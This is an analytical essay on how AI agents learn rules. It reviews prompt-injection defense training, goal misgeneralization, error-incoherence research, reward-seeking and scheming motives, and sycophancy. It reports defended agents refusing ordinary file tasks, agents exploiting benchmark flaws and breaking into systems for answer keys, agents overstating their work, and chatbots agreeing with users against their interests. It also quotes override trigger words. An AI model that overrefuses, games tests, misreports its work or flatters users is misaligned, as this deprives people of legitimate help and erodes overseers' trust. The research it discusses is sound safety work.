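Defense training is mainly a response to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or a file. Li and Zhao tested three defenses. StruQ separates trusted instructions from outside text with special markers and trains the model on harmless and malicious examples. SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe responses over ones that carry out an attack. Meta SecAlign, Meta's version, uses a separate label for untrusted text.

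The researchers gave the agents 97 ordinary tasks involving files, messages, banking and travel, with at most ten steps each. They added attack-like phrases to about 30% of what the agents' tools returned, but included no real attacks.

| Model | Defense | Valid first step | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
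| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step, the agent has seen only its instructions and the task, so no planted phrase could have caused a failure there. StruQ agents mostly produced commands that the software couldn't read, while SecAlign agents refused. One SecAlign agent, asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, answered that it could not interact with file systems, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. It repeated this answer until it ran out of steps.

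Retrying can average out variance but not bias, so it helps only if the failures are partly random. An undefended agent needed two steps to find that report. The defended agent refused on 47% of first steps. If it had refused at random at that rate, it would have completed two valid steps within ten attempts more than 99% of the time. It failed because the same task produced the same refusal each time.

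One of SecAlign's training examples suggests how a model could learn this. The user asks for the contents of a file, which include a hidden instruction to delete everything. The preferred response warns about the instruction and declines to follow it, but never lists the contents. A model could learn from this to ignore hidden instructions, or that refusing file tasks is safe.

The study overstates some of its results. Its headline comparison is that defended agents run out of steps on 99% of tasks and undefended ones on 13%, but the first figure is for Mistral and the second is for Llama. With the defense, Mistral's rate rose from 49.5% to 99.0% and Llama's from 13.4% to 36.1%. The shares of finished and timed-out tasks add up to 100% for every agent. Either no agent ever finished with a wrong answer, which is hard to believe of models this small, or the study counted wrong answers as finished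 tasks.

Meta SecAlign agents finished almost as many tasks as the undefended Llama-3, a counterexample to the basic conflict Li and Zhao describe between defense and competence. When the researchers labeled tool outputs as untrusted, the agents finished 89.7% of tasks and never warned about the planted phrases. The researchers consider this a failure to defend, but most users would want an agent to ignore a stray phrase and finish the job.

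### Which cue the models had learned

Li and Zhao argue that defended models learned *trigger words* such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass", which were common in the attacks in the training data but rare in the harmless examples. Attacks also tended to appear at the end of the text and involve security topics, so a model could have learned any of these patterns. To find out which, the researchers divided the 61 harmless texts into two groups and counted refusals.

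| Defended model | Trigger word in a general text | Trigger word in a security text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

The undefended models refused none of them. The SecAlign models would help someone "override timeout settings", but often refused texts such as one about bypassing certificate checks during software development. Li and Zhao conclude that StruQ taught models to react to the trigger words alone, while SecAlign taught them to react when those words appear with security terms.

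The difference between the two SecAlign columns is too large to be chance, so security terms mattered. But every text contained a trigger word. Testing every combination of the two cues, as the robot experiment did, would also require security texts without trigger words and texts with neither. Without those, we can't tell whether the SecAlign models were reacting to security terms alone, or whether StruQ's 70% reflects a model that fails on most requests of any kind.

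Results on attacks give mixed support to the trigger-word account. Meta SecAlign fits it, letting through only 2.8% of attacks that contained typical trigger words, compared with 53.4% of direct requests without them. But SecAlign on Llama let through about as many attacks that tried to override instructions (75%) as attacks that used a cover story (73%), even though the overrides should contain more trigger words.

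Li and Zhao also report that defense training made models worse at refusing attacks. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on the difficult attacks fell by 56 percentage points, from 82.7% without a defense to 26.7% with SecAlign. However, 160 of the 289 attacks (55%) were in the test because undefended models had refused them and defended ones had not, so the selection could account for most of the drop. Some attacks were also direct requests from the user, which StruQ and SecAlign were not designed to stop.

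The evidence that these two defenses damaged ordinary tool use is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made models less secure. It's also reasonably clear that the models learned some surface cue, but less clear which one.

### Always ask before deleting files

The costs and benefits of a chosen rule are easiest to see in a small case. Suppose an agent must ask its user before it deletes any file. Let $p$ be the chance that a deletion is a mistake, $q$ the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, $L$ the cost of losing the file and $c$ the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

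$$p\,q\,L>c.$$

Suppose that asking the user before deleting a file takes one minute, a mistaken deletion destroys ten hours of work, and the user catches nine in ten mistakes when asked. Asking then saves time on average if more than about one in 540 deletions would be a mistake.

The table compares three agents that each make 1,000 deletions, five of them mistakes. One never asks, one always asks, and one uses judgment and asks before 50 of the deletions, including four of the five mistakes. The table gives the expected time lost with each agent, in minutes.

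| Conditions | Never asks | Always asks | Uses judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 1,300 | 890 |
| Unfamiliar files, so judgment finds only one mistake | 3,000 | 1,300 | 2,510 |
| User tires of 1,000 questions and catches two mistakes in ten | 3,000 | 3,400 | 890 |
| Backups exist, so a lost file costs five minutes | 25 | 1,003 | 57 |

Under ordinary conditions, good judgment is more efficient than the rule of always asking, which leads to 995 questions about harmless deletions. The rule is better when the agent can't tell which files matter or when someone tries to manipulate the agent. For example, an attacker might claim in a note that the owner has approved the deletion and that backups exist. An agent that uses judgment has to decide whether to believe the note, but one that always asks can ignore it.

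The rule to ask first works only if someone reads the questions. Once the user approves everything automatically, asking does more harm than good. When the agent works overnight, a single question can delay it for eight hours, which is a serious problem if it needs to remove a file that is exposing passwords.

"Deleting" is also a proxy for permanent loss. A better rule might be to ask before any change that the agent can't undo. The agent would then ask before overwriting the only copy of a report but not before deleting a file that has a backup, though it would have to know which backups exist. OpenAI's similar guidance on side effects favors reversible actions and weighs caution against finishing quickly. Mowshowitz notes that in October 2026 OpenAI moved this guidance from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override, so a user clearing out temporary files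 can tell the agent to stop asking.

A developer who trains the rule into an agent still has to check which version it learned. It would help to ask the agent to delete a sentence from a draft and, separately, to save a blank page over the only copy of a contract. An agent that has learned to react to the word "delete" will ask before deleting the sentence but overwrite the contract without asking.

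## When a learned rule is an alignment failure

An agent that reacts to the word "delete" instead of to permanent loss has learned the wrong rule, but that isn't necessarily an *alignment failure*, which is behavior in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, as opposed to merely failing at the task. The argument that learned rules could lead to serious alignment failures has four premises:

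1. The training data fit more than one goal.
2. Training picks among those goals by its own preferences, such as simplicity, and not by what the developers meant.
3. The choice makes no difference to behavior until conditions change.
4. A capable system may then pursue the wrong goal competently.

### From ambiguous training to a wrong goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the first premise precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $S$ the set of conditions available for training. The training environment is *ambiguous* between the two goals if the same policies are best for both in every condition in $S$. The goals *substantially diverge* if, in some condition, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are two such goals.

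Suppose training could produce any agent that is fully capable in the training conditions, and the training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals that diverge elsewhere. Then it can be proved that training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and it shows only that this outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

The paper by Friedl and colleagues is mainly about honesty. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty to train a network. If every label is right, an honest network, which labels code by whether it works, and an imitator, which labels it as the engineer would, both score 1,000. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. If the engineer consistently misses one kind of bug, and 30 of the 1,000 pieces contain it, the honest network scores 970 and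 the imitator still scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes of this kind, every fully capable agent imitates the evaluator.

Developers can make the first premise false by removing the ambiguity, as Langosco's team did by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. That works when somebody has thought of the other goal and can supply correct feedback. Developers can't, for example, label a bug that nobody can find. They could plant subtle bugs themselves, but then the network might learn to recognize planted bugs.

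One objection to the second premise is that training might favor the intended goal. The theorem assumes that training doesn't favor some capable agents over others, but real training does. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and developers also train them on descriptions of the intended behavior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training strengthens, counts this as a reason to expect intended motives. It also points out that a model with the intended motives earns less than the maximum reward wherever the reward is flawed. The image classifiers had no such text to learn from, and they relied on the background.

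A goal that doesn't show in behavior may still be visible inside the system. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree that people can read. The agent trained in a small grid world where the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. It learned the wrong goal, as did agents built on ordinary networks, but only the tree let people see this by reading the policy. A new tree trained in varied worlds handled random layouts and was still readable. Nobody can read a large language model this way. Developers can also test a model in new conditions before release, although a model that recognizes a test could behave well until the test is over.

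The fourth premise depends on what counts as pursuing a goal. Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be capable of achieving some other goal in the new conditions. Taken literally, this requirement is too easy to meet, because an agent that falls into lava is capable of achieving the goal of falling into lava. The definition needs a limit on which goals count, such as the plausibility weights that Langosco and colleagues used. Even with that limit, a system in unfamiliar conditions may fail erratically without pursuing any goal.

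### Erratic failures and consistent ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same question repeatedly, at least 30 times in most experiments, and split the errors into bias (a consistent wrong outcome) and variance (outcomes that change from run to run). Their main measure, *error incoherence*, is the share of error that comes from variance.

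For a single software test, the measure is easy to work out. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model passes in a share $p$ of its runs. Then

$$\text{error}=1-p,\qquad \text{bias}^2=(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p),$$

and error incoherence is variance divided by error, which is simply $p$. A model that always fails the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that fails half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

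The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to survive. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025.

The most consistent finding was that errors became more erratic as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more erratic.

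Model size had no such consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

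Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent can't average an email it has already sent with other attempts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They make an exception for bad goals that developers do train for, so they consider reward hacking relatively more important.

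The study ran one finished model repeatedly and did not retrain it on different samples, so its variance is not the variance that take-the-best keeps low. Suppose ten training runs produce nine agents that go for the coin and one that runs to the end of the level. Anyone who tests that last agent 30 times, with the coin where the agent will miss it, sees the same failure every time, which counts as pure bias. Across the ten training runs, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance. The study therefore can't show how often training produces a bad goal.

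### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that we can learn little about a model's danger from its error incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has an error incoherence of 25%. A better model, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, has an eighth of the error and far less bias, but its error incoherence is 80%. RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured that a very capable model won't pursue goals against people's interests just because its tiny errors are mostly variance.

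Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that such a model would still be safer, because its unwanted goals would differ between runs and over time. This is a fair point about plans that need many steps or many cooperating copies, but the variation helps less when a single run can do the damage.

RobertM's other objection is harder to answer. A model that always fails a test may lack the ability to pass it, so high bias need not mean a wrong goal. High variance doesn't have to mean confusion either. A commenter on the critique noted that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to randomize, so a perfect player would look erratic by this measure.

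The research team accepted some of the criticism. In one reply, the team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across samples and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. It revised its blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts because, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The difference between long and short attempts could then come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* distinguishes between models that lose track of earlier information, models that never look for information they need, and models that weigh it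 wrongly. It suggests repeating the important facts just before the decision, which should correct only the first kind of failure, but reports no results.

The finding about long tasks still holds as a correlation despite these objections. The conclusion about future AI is much weaker, partly because of the choice of tasks. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful gap between the training objective and the intended one, so the results provide little evidence about models whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

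### Repeated runs of newer models

Newer models still give erratic results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If a model solved a task in a share $p$ of its runs, they scored its consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if it always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller ones often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

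*AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GLM-5.1, a mid-range coding model. In five runs on 32 test cases, the model always passed 15, always failed one and had mixed results on 16. It failed each of those 16 between one and four times, and the case it never passed five times, so between 76% and 93% of its failures were on cases it also passed at least once.

But some faults recur reliably. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined 494 successful runs on a set of science tasks and found that 67% had exploited a flaw in the test, mostly by finding the paper behind the task and copying its solution. The rate was 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6. A measure that splits errors into bias and variance would not count these exploits as errors, because the test scored the runs as correct.

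### A bundle of rules or a goal

A model that copies solutions might have learned a trick for one kind of task, or it might have learned to pursue a high score by any available means. The difference matters because a model with a general goal can find new tricks, while a single learned trick is limited to conditions similar to those that produced it.

Training searches for weights that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that the resulting network might itself carry out a search, choosing actions by how well they serve an objective of its own. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) separates this from goal misgeneralization because a mesa-optimizer's objective can differ outright from the training objective, and the system may have reason to hide the difference.

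*Shard theory*, which Alex Turner and others developed, starts from many small rules, each tied to a context. It treats reward as strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, not as something the system aims for. In Turner's example, a robot rewarded for collecting trash learns roughly this rule: if the trash detector is active near the center of view, run a particular grabbing movement. Heuristic circuits for arithmetic are also tied to context, but they compute answers rather than choose actions.

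*The behavioral selection model* puts both views in one framework. A pattern inside the AI gains influence if the actions it favors cause training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motive can do equally well by this standard:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or something close to it, such as keeping their influence over the model's behavior.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long run and seek reward because it keeps them in place until they can get it.
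- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower motives and habits that together earn the maximum reward, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a grader in another.

The essay's main argument against highly piecemeal kludges is that new tasks favor general motives. When a model has no rule for a kind of problem but can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens the general motive behind its success. Language models learn general patterns of text in much the same way, because training reinforces a general pattern far more often than a memorized sentence.

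*Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model. Suppose a model reasons about reward in a share $p$ of its attempts and earns $a$ on average when it does, while its local habits earn $b$ in the rest. The average reward is

$$J=pa+(1-p)b.$$

If $p$ and $b$ follow S-shaped (logistic) curves in some underlying settings, training moves those settings in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(a-b)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)\,b(1-b).$$

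With $p=0.01$, $a=0.7$ and $b=0.3$, the first push is about 0.004 and the second about 0.21. In a single environment, local skill improves some 50 times faster at first, and as it catches up with $a$, the advantage of thinking about reward disappears. If there are 100 environments, and a habit of seeking reward carries over fully between them but local skills don't carry over at all, the first push becomes 0.4, nearly twice the second. Varied training, which fixed the coin agents' problem, could here favor reward seeking, a more worrying motive.

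The toy model assumes that seeking reward helps at the start and transfers well. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. *The behavioral selection model* also gives reasons to expect kludges. Narrow rules work faster than reasoning about reward, and if developers use only a handful of reward schemes, one motive for each may be enough. Early training could also determine whether a model learns kludges or seeks reward, for example if it gets penalized for a hack a few times and never tries it again.

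Evidence from current models is mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its target. The agent could plan toward this goal, and it reached the target 99.2% of the time. But when the researchers removed the door, the agent was still drawn toward the key, which was now useless. They conjecture that it had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

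*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that observing a hack doesn't establish which kind of motive produced it. The same hack could come from a wish for reward, a wish to look successful, a bundle of habits or a longer plan. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. That description fits the Claude model that broke into other systems for an answer key better than it fits the models that gave up after one attempted hack.

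The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. *The behavioral selection model* defines a motive so broadly that "close every bracket you open" counts as one. A rule becomes more like a goal as it covers more situations and produces the same result in more ways. Researchers can measure both properties without deciding what the system really wants.

### Four tests for a learned rule

If a system still acts skillfully when it fails, but toward another goal, as the coin agents did, that suggests an alignment failure. If its performance breaks down, the failure is a plain mistake.

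Agents' own reports are a poor guide to whether they have failed. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models overstated what they had done in 27.4% of runs under ordinary conditions and in 61.4% when the researchers combined several hazards, such as planted instructions and faulty apps. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found overclaiming in 78% of 800 research runs by eight models. Using another model as a checker helps only partly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best model identified the exact step where a run went wrong in 63.2% of short science runs, but no model did so in more than 26.8% of long software runs.

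More training may weaken a learned rule if it includes cases where the rule fails. But it will strengthen the rule if following it is rewarded in every case, or if the reward itself favors the rule.

*How bad is the worst case?* Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the value $V$ of using an AI system with two reference points. One is the value $V_0$ of not using it. The other is the value $V_\perp$ of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, as if all the benefits of past human effort were gone. The degree of harm is then

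$$\frac{V_0-V}{V_0-V_\perp}.$$

A robot that knocks over a vase scores just above 0, and a system that undoes everything people have built scores about 1. But because $V$ is an average, a system that does no harm 99 times and destroys everything once scores 0.01, the same as one that does slight damage every time. The worst case therefore needs its own estimate, and Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason.

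Here is how the tests apply to three rules.

| Test | Last-digit addition | Hospital marker in X-rays | Chatbot that agrees with its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does skill survive? | No, the sum is just wrong | No, it can't detect pneumonia at a new hospital | Yes, it argues well for the wrong answer |
| Does the failure show? | Yes, with a calculator | Not on scans from the same hospitals | Rarely to the user |
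| Does more training strengthen it? | Yes, but the rule is correct | Yes, if the scans come from the same hospitals | Yes, if users' approval is the reward |
| How bad is the worst case? | Usually small | Missed illness throughout a hospital | Support for a dangerous decision |

The addition rule is harmless in most uses because it holds under all conditions. Wrong answers come from the rough estimate of the sum. A sum used to set a drug dose would still need checking, which an ordinary program can do.

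The X-ray rule isn't an alignment failure in any useful sense. The classifier's ability to identify hospitals only leads it to give bad diagnoses, even if one could call identifying hospitals its goal. The rule is still the one in the table most likely to hurt someone without anyone noticing. Developers can expose it by testing the classifier at a hospital that supplied no training scans, and they should do so before any doctor relies on the classifier.

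The first test for the chatbot compares its answers to two versions of a question. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking a heart medicine suddenly. If the chatbot correctly warns against it when the user offers no opinion, but approves when the user says they feel fine and plan to stop, it has the knowledge but isn't using it for the user's benefit. That is an alignment failure whether the cause is a general goal of pleasing users or a narrow habit of confirming what they say. The developer has to make the comparison, because the user sees only one answer and has no reason to suspect it.
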